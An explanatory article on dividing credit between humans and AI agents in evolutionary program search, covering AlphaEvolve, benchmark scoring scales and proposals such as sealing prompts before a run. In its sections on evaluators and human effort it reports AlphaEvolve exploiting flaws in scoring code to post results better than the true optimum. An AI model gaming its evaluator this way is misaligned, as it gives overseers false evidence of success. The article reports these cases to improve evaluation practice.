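# How much of an AI agent's result is its own when humans supply the starting point

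## What human-seeded starting points are and why they blur credit

AI agents can improve computer programs with little supervision. They rewrite a piece of code, run it, measure the result and try again. Most are given a working program to start from, called the seed, and a way of scoring it, and they return a program with a better score. When people wrote the seed, part of the final program's performance was there before the agent made its first edit.

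Google's data centers supply a good example. A system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines, and it ranks the machines for each job with a scoring rule. A poor rule strands resources: a machine runs out of memory while half its processor sits idle, and no further job fits. The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), credits a coding agent of the same name with discovering a better rule, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper behind the announcement, print the rule. Let c be the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and m the same ratio for memory. Then

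score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The terms c + m favor machines with plenty to spare. The sum m/c + c/m reaches its minimum when c equals m, so it favors machines on which the job would use up processor and memory in equal proportion.

The white paper, unlike the announcement, also states that the search started from the rule Google already had in production. Google's engineers had also supplied the simulator that scored each candidate and reduced the placement problem to two resources. None of this makes the 0.7% wrong, because Google measured it across its fleet after switching rules. But Novikov and colleagues do not print the old rule, so a reader cannot tell whether the new one is a single small edit of it or very different. Nor can a reader tell whether a search using much less compute would have found the new rule with the same simulator.

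### The search loop

AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary code search, in which a language model edits programs, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones go back to the model for further editing. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) names FunSearch (2024) as the foundational system of this type. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files with hundreds of lines.

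1. The user supplies a seed and marks the blocks that the system may change. The seed must run from end to end, but it can be crude: functions that return a constant will do. Code outside the marked blocks stays fixed. The user also supplies the evaluator, a program that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
2. The system draws a parent from its database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration. In the first rounds there is little to draw on except the seed.
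3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and a set of instructions. Users can add background such as equations, code snippets or research papers.
4. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to put in its place. In the white paper's worked example the parent is a small image classifier. The model doubles its residual blocks (the repeated units of the network) from three to six and swaps the training optimizer for a variant that penalizes large weights. Applying the edits to the parent gives a child program.
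5. The evaluator runs the child, often on easy tests first so that broken programs cost little.
6. The child and its scores go into the database, which serves as the archive. It retains a varied stock of programs as well as the top scorers, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that pays off later.

Steps 2 to 6 then repeat, typically for thousands of model calls. The winning program is the result of successive edits to the seed program, 15 of them in AlphaEvolve's search for faster matrix multiplication. Some of the seed's code may survive unchanged in the winner, some may survive as structure that later edits filled in, and some may be gone.

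Other systems vary the details, but Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, describe the general pattern as sampling parents, mutating them, evaluating the results, admitting some to the population and pruning it when it is full. They built 12 versions that differ only in how the system picks parents and how it asks the model for changes. They call such a system a harness. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that makes it an agent, including its loop, tools, memory and rules for choosing what to try next.

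*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a simpler loop without the population. It has three main files. One holds the data preparation and evaluation code, which the agent must not change. Another, `train.py`, holds a complete small language model with its optimizer and training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of instructions that the human writes and revises. The agent edits `train.py`, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts unseen text. It keeps the change if the result improved and discards it otherwise. It can run about twelve experiments an hour.

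*AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) applies this loop to GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one heavy computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a given chip. The agent edits one kernel file. If the new version passes a series of correctness checks and beats the best throughput so far by more than 1%, it becomes the new starting point. Otherwise, the system restores the previous version. The agent moves on to another kernel after five failures in a row, after two hours, or once the kernel reaches 90% of the chip's peak performance or has doubled in speed. Every edit starts from the best version so far, so the path from seed to result is a single chain of accepted edits.

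### What people supply besides the seed

Karpathy's setup shows why the seed needs its own name. The starter code is all the files the agent receives at the start, and the seed is one of them, `train.py`. The evaluator is in a file the agent may read and run but never edit. The scaffold comes from elsewhere, since Karpathy suggests pointing an existing coding agent such as Claude or Codex at the folder. If a person improved any of these pieces, the final score might rise even with the same model doing the editing.

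The formulation is harder to see because it need not be a file. It is the way somebody turned a problem into something a program can search, and it determines which solutions the search can reach. The Borg rule receives only a job's processor and memory needs and a machine's free processor and memory, so no amount of search will produce a rule that uses network traffic. Mathematics allows a wider choice of formulations. Novikov and colleagues explain that a user looking for an optimal geometric object can have AlphaEvolve evolve the object's description directly, a function that constructs the object, or a search program that looks for it within a time limit. They found that different choices suit different problems, so whoever chooses well has done some of the solving.

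Work outside the big laboratories suggests the same. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) covers eleven experiments in which a coding agent tried to improve published methods, for example by making them faster. In most, the agent needed no hint about technical direction. The paper concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to deciding what to improve and verifying that the improvement is real. It treats human judgment as the one contribution the pipeline could not do without.

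### Three kinds of benchmark

The goal of algorithm search is to find a better procedure or a better mathematical object. Some tasks concern mathematical bounds, such as the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. Any valid arrangement with more spheres than the record raises the known lower bound. Other tasks concern heuristics for practical problems, such as scheduling a job to meet a deadline on cheap cloud machines. Sakarvadia and colleagues include that scheduling task, along with packing 26 circles into a square and finding a short route through 100 cities. Their agents receive an objective, an evaluator and an initial seed, which is the same for every system they compare.

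The starting point can also be game-playing code. *OptiArena* (Peng and Wang, 2026) gives a model a runnable program that plays a game such as Othello or Connect 4, and allows the model five rounds of edits inside a fixed minimal scaffold. It separates three programs that are easy to confuse: a deliberately weak starter, a competent player that serves as the seed in a separate set of runs, and a reference hidden from the model, often a strong game engine, that the evaluator uses to score candidates.

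Kernel optimization means making a function run faster without changing its output. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets 99 such tasks, built from widely used code libraries for ordinary processors. The agent gets a plain C++ version written with simple loops, the function's signature and data types, and tools to compile, evaluate and disassemble its code. It can call those tools up to 40 times, but it isn't told the exact input sizes. If an expert's version takes time tᵢ on hidden workload i and the agent's takes tᵢ′, the score is the geometric mean of tᵢ/tᵢ′ over all workloads, or zero if the agent's code fails any correctness check. A score of 1 therefore means the agent's code matches the expert's speed on average, however slow the starting code was. AutoKernel gives the agent much more to start from, with 18 starter kernels that already use known optimization techniques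 and a 909-line instruction document that includes a ranked list of things to try.

Starting material varies most in machine-learning engineering, which covers the code that trains models. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the range. Suites derived from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, give the agent a fixed dataset and require predictions. PostTrainBench gives it a base language model to turn into a useful assistant. MLS-Bench gives it one component of a machine-learning system, with the component's boundary already drawn. AI4AI-Bench itself gives the agent a complete research repository with a working training algorithm, four hours on one GPU and a proxy measure of quality that takes little compute. Only the source code carries over to a fresh run of up to twelve hours, which trains a model. An evaluator the agent never had access to then scores that model.

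The three kinds of starting point differ in how much of the answer they already contain. A random arrangement of spheres contains almost none of it, while a research repository contains a method that its authors thought good enough to use.

### One score, three questions

People use a score from such a benchmark, or a headline gain like the 0.7%, to judge at least three things: whether the result is new or useful, whether the search system is good, and whether the language model inside it is capable. A result's usefulness depends on how it compares with the best existing alternative, regardless of who wrote the seed. Judging the search system requires comparing it with other ways of searching from the same seed. Judging the model requires comparing it with other models in the same scaffold and accounting for what the seed and the hints contributed.

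AutoKernel's abstract describes an agent that refines kernels through hundreds of experiments, then reports a kernel that runs an operation called RMSNorm 5.29 times as fast as the default in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. However, the results table attributes those timings to the starter kernels, before the agent's loop has changed them. The kernel is useful to anyone who needs a fast RMSNorm, but its speed is no evidence about the search loop. What it implies about a model's ability depends on who wrote the starters, which Jaber and Jaber do not say. They do report separate results from the loop itself, including a kernel that took first place on a public leaderboard.

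FunSearch found large cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line and are of real interest to mathematicians. According to Novikov and colleagues, it used small language models and gained nothing from larger ones. The search worked and the result was valuable, but the discovery was not evidence of a powerful language model.

An AI agent can also make a skilled edit that nobody needed. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Engineers had already optimized the design heavily, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement presents the change as a contribution to the upcoming chip, but Novikov and colleagues add that other software, used later in the design process, had independently found the same improvement. The edit is still some evidence of the model's skill,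 but the chip would have had the improvement without it.

### Why the question about the model matters

The model's own share matters beyond engineering because people use these scores to judge how far AI can carry out AI research unaided. People worry about or hope for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process of building AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. Chi and colleagues cite this prospect as motivation for their benchmark. They also concede that "a model cannot be separated from the framework that runs it", so they score combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort. Huang and colleagues give a similar warning about their results, whose rows compare whole systems.

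Such caution tends to be lost when results are reported elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes, which together gave an 11% speedup in training a somewhat larger model. Kahn wrote that many people were struck by how close this came to self-improving AI, but he pointed out that the agent was tuning a different and much smaller model than itself. Critics objected that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that automate the search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Both sides were arguing about how much the language model added to the loop, which the 11% figure does not measure. The figure also does not account for the seed, a working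 training program that Karpathy supplied and the 20 changes improved.

Google DeepMind's language has moved in the same direction. Its later progress report, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), uses the phrase "capacity for autonomous discovery", which describes the loop between seed and result better than the whole process.

A strong seed raises the final score, so a reader who credits the model with the whole score will overrate the model. It also leaves less room for improvement, so a reader who looks only at the gain may underrate a model that did something difficult. Both errors carry over into economists' forecasts of the pace of AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses AI research benchmarks from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, as a direct measure of "AI's standalone contribution to discovery". It acknowledges that a good overall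 metric is hard to find and that existing results are difficult to place on a common scale. Its preferred data would show separately what a research budget buys when spent on agents, on people, and on both working together. An agent's score from a human-written seed belongs in the combined category.

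## Listing everything the humans supplied

To divide a combined score between the people and the agent, an evaluator first needs a list of what the people supplied. The ten inputs below cover most of the ways a person can pass knowledge to an agent that searches for programs. The evaluator should fill in all ten and write "not reported" where the paper lacks the information, because readers tend to take a blank to mean "none".

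The table lists everything the humans supplied to AlphaEvolve. One column comes from the white paper by Novikov and colleagues, and the other from a follow-up paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which applied the system to 67 mathematical problems. The follow-up is more informative because it includes runs with and without hints on several of these problems and describes the problems on which the system fell short.

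| Input | How it can carry knowledge | Novikov and colleagues | Georgiev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | An expert can tell which records look beatable | Two outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems with new records; four tasks came from Google's engineering | 67 problems from the authors, their colleagues and, in one case, an AI literature search |
| Formulation | It fixes which solutions the search can reach | The same two mathematicians advised on it | Usually a search program for one problem size, sometimes a general formula |
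| Evaluator | A graded score shows which way to go | Includes a data-center simulator | Hand-built scores, some revised after the system exploited them |
| Seed | It may contain part of the answer | Simple or random for most mathematics; production code for job scheduling | Simple programs |
| Editable region | It points to where improvement is likely and protects what works | Marked blocks of code | In one experiment, borrowed code that the system could call but not change |
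| Hints in the prompt | They can name the right method | Optional equations, code and papers | From none to working code for a known construction |
| Known best score | It shows that a better answer exists | A yardstick in the published results | Stated in the prompt in at least one experiment |
| Tools | A solver contains methods that people worked out | Standard numerical libraries | Numerical libraries, plus separate AI systems for proofs |
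| Interventions during the run | A person who sees partial results can redirect the search | The loop is described as autonomous | Several rounds of new hints on some problems |
| Runs discarded | Keeping the best of many attempts can pass luck off as skill | Number of attempts not reported | Failures described, but no count of attempts for each problem |

Humans can supply the same knowledge in several ways. A researcher who knows that good circle packings have larger circles in the middle can write this in the prompt, build it into the seed or restrict the formulation to such layouts. Novikov and colleagues report that their searches for mathematical constructions all began from a simple or random starting point, which rules out the seed, but such knowledge could still have entered through the prompt or the formulation. The two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao,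 later co-wrote the 67-problem study.

### Choosing the problem and its form

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve does best on constructions that are already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes time. Someone who can recognize such problems raises the success rate by choosing them before any search begins.

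The clearest measurements of how much a formulation helps come from work on the uncertainty inequality, a problem in Fourier analysis. The Fourier transform f̂ of a function f describes f as a mixture of frequencies, and A(f) is the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For every function the problem allows, the product A(f)·A(f̂) is at least some constant C, whose exact value nobody knows. The product for any allowed function is therefore an upper bound on C, and the aim is to find a function that makes it small.

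No computer can search all functions, so a person has to pick a family. Earlier mathematicians had multiplied a bell curve by a sum of four terms, each a standard polynomial with an adjustable coefficient, and reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve adjusted the coefficients within the same family and reached 0.3521. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, repeated the search with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and with two much simpler methods. All three stopped at 0.3521. The researchers then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials, because the original scaling caused numerical trouble with more terms. With the same budget of $20 each, all three methods reached 0.3482. The reformulation lowered the result by 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 that AlphaEvolve's search had gained over the earlier mathematicians.

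ShinkaEvolve had only one run with each formulation. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because three different methods agreed both before and after the change. But this is only one problem, and 0.3482 was not a record, since other mathematicians had already reached 0.32831 with a different family of polynomials. When Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve that family and had it choose where the polynomial touches zero without crossing it, it matched 0.32831 with six such points and reached 0.3216 with twelve. So most of the drop from 0.3521 to 0.3216 came from a family of polynomials that people had chosen. An unpublished result by three mathematicians reached 0.3102, and Georgiev and colleagues suspect that matching it would require another setup.

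A formulation can also limit a search. Good packings of 26 circles in a unit square include circles with radii up to about 0.13. When Gideoni and colleagues capped the radius at 0.1, every method they tried finished with the same total radius, 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without the cap.

### The evaluator and the editable region

An evaluator can guide a search as well as score its results. One of the 67 problems is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues scored how far each pair of cylinders was from the correct distance, which shows how close a failed arrangement came, whereas a count of touching cylinders would not. They found that this made the search faster and more successful. AlphaEvolve produced an arrangement with almost no error within two hours. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues favored simple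 numbers by having the evaluator round every number in a candidate solution to the nearest whole or half number and by asking in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers.

People also repair evaluators after the search exposes flaws in them. Another of the 67 problems is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain, given how many connections it has. The first evaluator joined AlphaEvolve's sample points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut through a region no real network can occupy, and it scored better than the true optimum. The researchers could spot the fault because mathematicians had already proved the correct answer, a check they would not have had on an open problem. They replaced the lines with a valid bound, and the search then converged on the correct curve.

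Humans supply knowledge when they choose which code the agent can edit, because they can keep it away from code that already works. In Google's data centers, AlphaEvolve's scoring rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so even a bad rule cannot send a job to an unsuitable machine. Similarly, in a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models, AlphaEvolve could change how a large matrix multiplication is split into tiles, but not the arithmetic. The resulting rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. Google's engineers had already identified tile sizes as a bottleneck, so the agent did not have to discover that.

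### Hints, borrowed code and known records

Several of the 67 problems are small tests of how much hints help, because Georgiev and colleagues first ran AlphaEvolve on them without any. One asks for a good difference base, which is a set of whole numbers such that every number from 1 to n is the difference of two members. The score is the set's size squared, divided by n, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers everything up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat it unaided. It reached a new record of 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for generating Singer difference sets, a known construction, so the central idea came from the prompt.

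A hint can be much vaguer than that. For one problem, AlphaEvolve had to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every d-th term, for any d, stays between −2 and 2. Without guidance, it reached 200 terms before progress slowed. The researchers then suggested a sequence that is multiplicative or nearly so, meaning roughly that the term at position n × m is the product of the terms at positions n and m. With this hint, AlphaEvolve reached 380 terms in the same amount of time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

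Telling an agent what score is achievable can improve its result. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many of the grid's q² points as possible. In one version of the problem, AlphaEvolve at first left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then ran it again and told it that leaving out about q√q was possible, which is far more when q is large. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q√q, and eventually it matched the full amount. An evaluator should therefore list the known best score as a separate input, even when the prompt contains no advice about method.

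Code supplied by humans can also account for part of a result. One task was to split N! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N) into N factors and make the smallest factor as large as possible. AlphaEvolve invented elaborate methods of its own but did not find the algorithm that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland had published. When it was given his code, it beat the code's results for 20 values of N. For N = 200, for example, it raised the smallest factor from 56 to 59, which is optimal. It matched the code on the other values, but those ties are not evidence of skill, because the run started from the code's answer and could not finish below it. It made little difference whether AlphaEvolve could edit the code or only call it. In both cases it used the code only once, to get a first split.

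AlphaEvolve had no hints when it raised a lower bound from 1.0598 to 1.1219 on a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers. In other cases, it is unclear how much the hints contributed. One task was to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid without forming an isosceles triangle. The record was 110, and earlier researchers had spent months looking for 112. AlphaEvolve found 112 after a few days, but its prompt included advice that the best arrangements are probably close to having fourfold symmetry, with axes that may miss the exact center and most points near the edge. Georgiev and colleagues do not report a run without this advice, so readers cannot tell how much of the result came from the advice and how much from the search.

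They do conclude more generally that AlphaEvolve "has always performed much better" for users who were experts in the problem, and that insightful advice almost always led to significantly better results. Novikov and colleagues had found something similar on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. When they removed the problem-specific context from AlphaEvolve's prompts, average performance over three runs dropped on both tasks. However, that context included anything specific to the problem, so the drop does not show how much of the benefit came from expert advice.

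### One prompt with advice and one without

Gideoni and colleagues tested a published prompt more directly. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the 26-circle problem gives 2.635 as the best known total radius. It includes advice to vary the circle sizes, to try larger circles in the center and smaller ones at the edges, and to be wary of a purely hexagonal pattern. It also names optimization routines that can compute the radii once the centers are set.

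The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this default prompt and three times with a minimal one, which defines the task and supplies a function for checking solutions. Everything else stayed the same, including the seed. All three runs with the default prompt reached the result that ShinkaEvolve's developers had published, compared with one of the three runs with the minimal prompt.

Six runs are weak evidence. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, the default prompt would get three of the four successes by chance one time in five. The result is more believable because it agrees with what Georgiev and colleagues saw across many problems. The minimal-prompt runs also had human help, since they kept ShinkaEvolve's default seed.

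Prompt advice that helps one system can worsen another's results. Gideoni and colleagues' two simpler methods scored 2.632 and 2.636 with a minimal prompt, but 2.626 and 2.621 with ShinkaEvolve's default prompt. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt by watching the system make mistakes and adding advice to prevent them. If so, the dozen-line prompt contains lessons from earlier runs, and those runs appear nowhere in the results.

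### Effort that leaves no trace in the files

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised this concern soon after Google announced AlphaEvolve. The system has many settings, including what context to give, how to format prompts and how to stage the tests. *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) argues that finding the right settings for a problem may take a great deal of experience, insight and experimentation. Davis writes that it is "anybody's guess" how much of each went into the published results, so nobody outside Google could tell how well the system works without that tuning. He asks for the human time spent, the number of attempts with different settings and the computing resources used, for failures as well as successes. He also objects that, of more than 50 problems, the team published the statements of only the 13 on which AlphaEvolve set a record. He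 wonders, for example, whether it tried the kissing problem only in 11 dimensions, where the gap between the record and the proven upper limit is especially large.

Georgiev and colleagues report some of the human input to their 67-problem study. They put the average preparation time at no more than a few hours per problem. They set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. Their kissing-number results cover dimensions 1 to 11. They also give some costs, such as a few dollars in total for many runs with a cheap language model that beat the published record on one simple problem.

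The few hours of preparation per problem do not include the time the authors spent learning to use the system well. They write that their prompting improved with practice. On their first problem, they asked AlphaEvolve to propose mathematical functions directly and added their own search procedure, which restricted the system. AlphaEvolve did poorly and kept finding functions that exploited errors in the scoring. The authors only later settled on evolving search programs, the approach behind most of their results, and every later problem benefited from that lesson.

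Humans also intervened between runs, and a list of what the final prompt contained would miss those interventions. In one task, AlphaEvolve had to find a general method for overlapping any number of thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. Its first programs did worse than a known construction by the mathematician Uri Keich. The researchers told it to avoid the type of layout it had been using, but it still fell short. They then suggested Keich's construction as a starting point, and AlphaEvolve extended it to new numbers of triangles. The new programs did badly when the number of triangles was just above a power of two, so the researchers asked for a fix and got one. Each of these steps contributed to the finished program.

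Humans can also supply information by deciding to continue an experiment. On one inequality, where a higher score is better, a quick AlphaEvolve experiment reached 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of the score. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues ran their own experiment for longer. After a few hours AlphaEvolve also turned to gradient-based methods, and it eventually reached 0.961. The paper doesn't mention any hint about method, but the researchers now knew that a better answer existed and that more computing time might help.

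Neither AlphaEvolve paper gives the number of attempts behind each result, which can affect how a success should be interpreted. Suppose ShinkaEvolve's true chance of reaching the published circle packing with a minimal prompt is one in three per run. A team that makes five runs then has a 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, chance of at least one success. If the team reports only its best run, the system will look far more reliable than it is.

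### Sealing the prompt before the search

Gideoni and colleagues ask anyone who presents a discovery to disclose the domain knowledge and search setup behind it. Disclosing these afterward requires good records, and readers must trust that the published prompt is the one the agent received. A team can remove that doubt by sealing its inputs before the search starts.

1. The team puts the prompt, seed, evaluator, settings and any reference papers into one archive, along with a random string so that outsiders cannot guess the contents.
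2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the archive, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the archive produces a different hash, and finding a second archive with the same hash is practically impossible.
3. It posts the hash somewhere that records the date independently. The hash gives away nothing about the contents.
4. After the search, it releases the archive. Anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the files have not changed.

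A reader can then check which of the winning program's main ideas appear in the archive and therefore came from people. If the team changes the prompt partway through, it seals the new version too, which leaves a dated record of interventions. The team should also number its seals in one public log and open all of them at the end, because otherwise it could seal twenty prompts and open only the one that worked.

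Publishing a repository after the runs is less informative. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, cites the code repository for the 67-problem study by a version identifier dated July 11, 2026. The identifier is a hash, so it identifies exactly what the repository contained on that day. But the study had appeared eight months earlier, so the identifier doesn't show what AlphaEvolve received before its runs.

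A seal also cannot show what the language model retained from its training. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional solution to one geometric problem was almost the same as a published one, although nobody had given it the paper. On another problem with a well-known solution, it proposed the right function at once or within two rounds. Georgiev and colleagues tried to limit such recall by disguising some problems. In one case they asked AlphaEvolve to maximize a hidden score and told it only that the score was related to number theory. It still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying prime numbers, as important. Its final score was 0.938, short of the 0.9926 that the mathematician James Joseph Sylvester had obtained with the same kind of argument.

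## Scoring only the gain over the starting point

Once the human inputs are recorded, an evaluator can try to remove the seed's contribution from the final score. The obvious method is to subtract the seed's own score and credit the agent with the difference, but the agent's share then depends heavily on the scale used.

### One result, three shares

Suppose a naive version of a program takes 90 seconds. An engineer writes a seed that takes 30 seconds, which is 3 times as fast. The agent improves the seed until it takes 20 seconds, which is 4.5 times as fast as the naive version.

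| Scale | Seed's gain over naive code | Agent's gain over the seed | Agent's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 3 − 1 = 2 | 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 | 1.5 / 3.5 = 43% |
| Logarithm of speedup | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 | 0.41 / 1.50 = 27% |
| Running time saved | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 / 70 = 14% |

All three figures are correct, and each suits a different purpose. Time saved suits cases where the amount of work is fixed. If the program runs once a night, the agent accounts for 10 of the 70 seconds saved each night. Speedup suits cases where more work is always waiting. In an hour, the naive code finishes 40 runs, the seed 120 and the agent's version 180, so the agent accounts for 60 of the 140 extra runs.

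A log scale is the best default for dividing credit because the shares don't depend on who went first. Suppose the agent had first made the naive code 1.5 times as fast, and the engineer had then tripled its speed. The running time would have gone from 90 seconds to 60 and then to 20. The agent's share of the time saved would be 43% and its share of the speedup 14%, the reverse of before, although each contributed the same improvement as before. On the log scale, the agent's share is 27% in either order. Averaging on this scale also gives the geometric mean, which the KernelShift benchmark uses to combine workloads. This argument assumes that the two improvements multiply. If the agent's edit works only because of how the engineer laid out the data, no scale can separate their contributions.

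The agent's share also depends on how slow the naive version is. If the naive version took 180 seconds instead of 90, the agent's share would fall to 18% on the log scale and 6% of the time saved, even though the seed and the agent's work were the same. An evaluator who reports a share should publish all three running times so that readers can recompute it.

### Normalized gain

Many machine-learning tasks have no natural naive version. Benchmarks usually measure how much of the headroom the agent used instead, where headroom is the room for improvement left above the baseline. With a strong known solution as the reference,

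normalized gain = (agent's score − baseline's score) / (reference's score − baseline's score)

A score of 0 means the agent did not improve on the starting point, and 1 means it matched the reference. The score is negative if the agent made things worse and above 1 if it beat the reference. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang et al., 2025) used this measure on seven machine-learning competition tasks, with the top human participant as the reference. The best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between the starting point and the top human's score.

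Normalized gain still depends on the choice of scale. Suppose an expert's version of the program above takes 15 seconds and serves as the reference, with the seed as the baseline. The agent's normalized gain is then 50% in speedup, 58% in log speedup and 67% in running time. Running time now gives the highest figure, although it gave the agent the smallest share of the total.

One task in AI4AI-Bench, a suite of ten research repositories by Chi and colleagues, is to remove about 70% of a language model's weights while doing as little damage as possible. Damage is measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely next words. The repository's own method left a perplexity of 53.4, and a submission reduced it to 16.2. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so the submission closed 71% of the gap between the starting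 point and a perfect score. But perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction error, and the submission reduced that error by only 30%. Chi and colleagues use the 30% figure because other tasks in the suite report prediction error directly, and the results need a common scale.

Normalized gain also becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly as good as the reference. If the baseline classifies 89.5% of images correctly and the reference 90%, an agent that reaches 90.5% has a normalized gain of 2, although it improved by only one percentage point. Random variation of half a point between runs would change the normalized gain by 1.

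### Where four benchmarks put zero

RE-Bench, released in 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scores the starting solution 0 and an expert's reference solution 1. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent several finished methods and scores the worst of them 0 and the best 0.5. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has agents improve an established codebase and divides the gain by the full range of the metric. Chi and colleagues score the algorithm that comes with the repository 0.1.

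The last column of the table applies each rule to the same invented result. An agent starts with a classifier that is 80% accurate and raises its accuracy to 85%. The starting classifier is also the best human baseline, the worst baseline is 60% accurate and the expert reference is 90% accurate.

| Benchmark | What scores 0 | What marks the upper end | Starting code, unchanged | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
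| RE-Bench | The starting solution | Expert's reference solution at 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| MLS-Bench | The worst human baseline | Best human baseline at 0.5, perfection at 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| FML-bench | The starting code, or anything worse | A gain as large as the metric's full range at 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| AI4AI-Bench | A model with no useful information | Best possible value of the metric at 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

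The same five-point gain in accuracy scores anywhere from 0.05 to 0.63 across the four scales, so averages from different benchmarks cannot be compared. On two of the scales, an agent gets a positive score for returning the code it was given unchanged.

### RE-Bench and its later use

RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours. In one, the agent has to make a training script run faster without changing what it does. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR scores tasks about speed by the logarithm of the running time, and two tasks about prediction error, or loss, by log(loss − 1.5). The same reduction in loss therefore earns more credit as the loss approaches 1.5. Lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0 counts as much as lowering it from 3.5 to 2.5, because both halve the distance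 to 1.5.

METR has since used RE-Bench to estimate the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Kwa and colleagues needed a pass or fail for each attempt, so they set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked on the task for seven to nine hours. Pass-or-fail scoring is reasonable for comparing models with people, but it discards the gain over the starting point. An agent that greatly improves the starting solution but stops just short of the pass mark gets the same result as an agent that does nothing.

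The pass mark has also become too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's published run logs, gives pass rates of 7% for OpenAI's o1, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) retains five of the seven tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally strong on optimization tasks. A pass rate this close to 100% cannot show how much newer models have improved. The original continuous scores could, because they are not capped at the expert's level.

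### MLS-Bench

MLS-Bench has 140 tasks, each of which asks for a better version of one component of a machine-learning system. For a metric with a best possible value, such as accuracy, the score is

((x − worst baseline) / (best possible − worst baseline))^γ

where x is the agent's result and the exponent γ is chosen so that the best baseline scores exactly 0.5. Suppose the baselines range from 70% to 90% accuracy. Then γ is about 1.7, and an agent that reaches 80% scores 0.15, while one that reaches 95% scores 0.73. For metrics with no upper limit, a different curve flattens out toward 1. An agent that beats the worst baseline by twice as much as the best baseline does scores 0.8.

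Lyu and colleagues test every submission in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and take the geometric mean of the scores. A method that scores zero in one setting therefore scores zero for the whole task. Different human baselines may win in different settings, so the best single baseline averages 42.6 out of 100 across the benchmark instead of 50.

The agents receive the complete code of all the baselines, so an agent could get roughly the human score by resubmitting the best one unchanged. The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0 after up to three test runs per task. That is 6.6 points below the human score, even though 36.0 looks substantial on this scale. The agent beat the human average in two of the twelve research areas, robotics and optimization.

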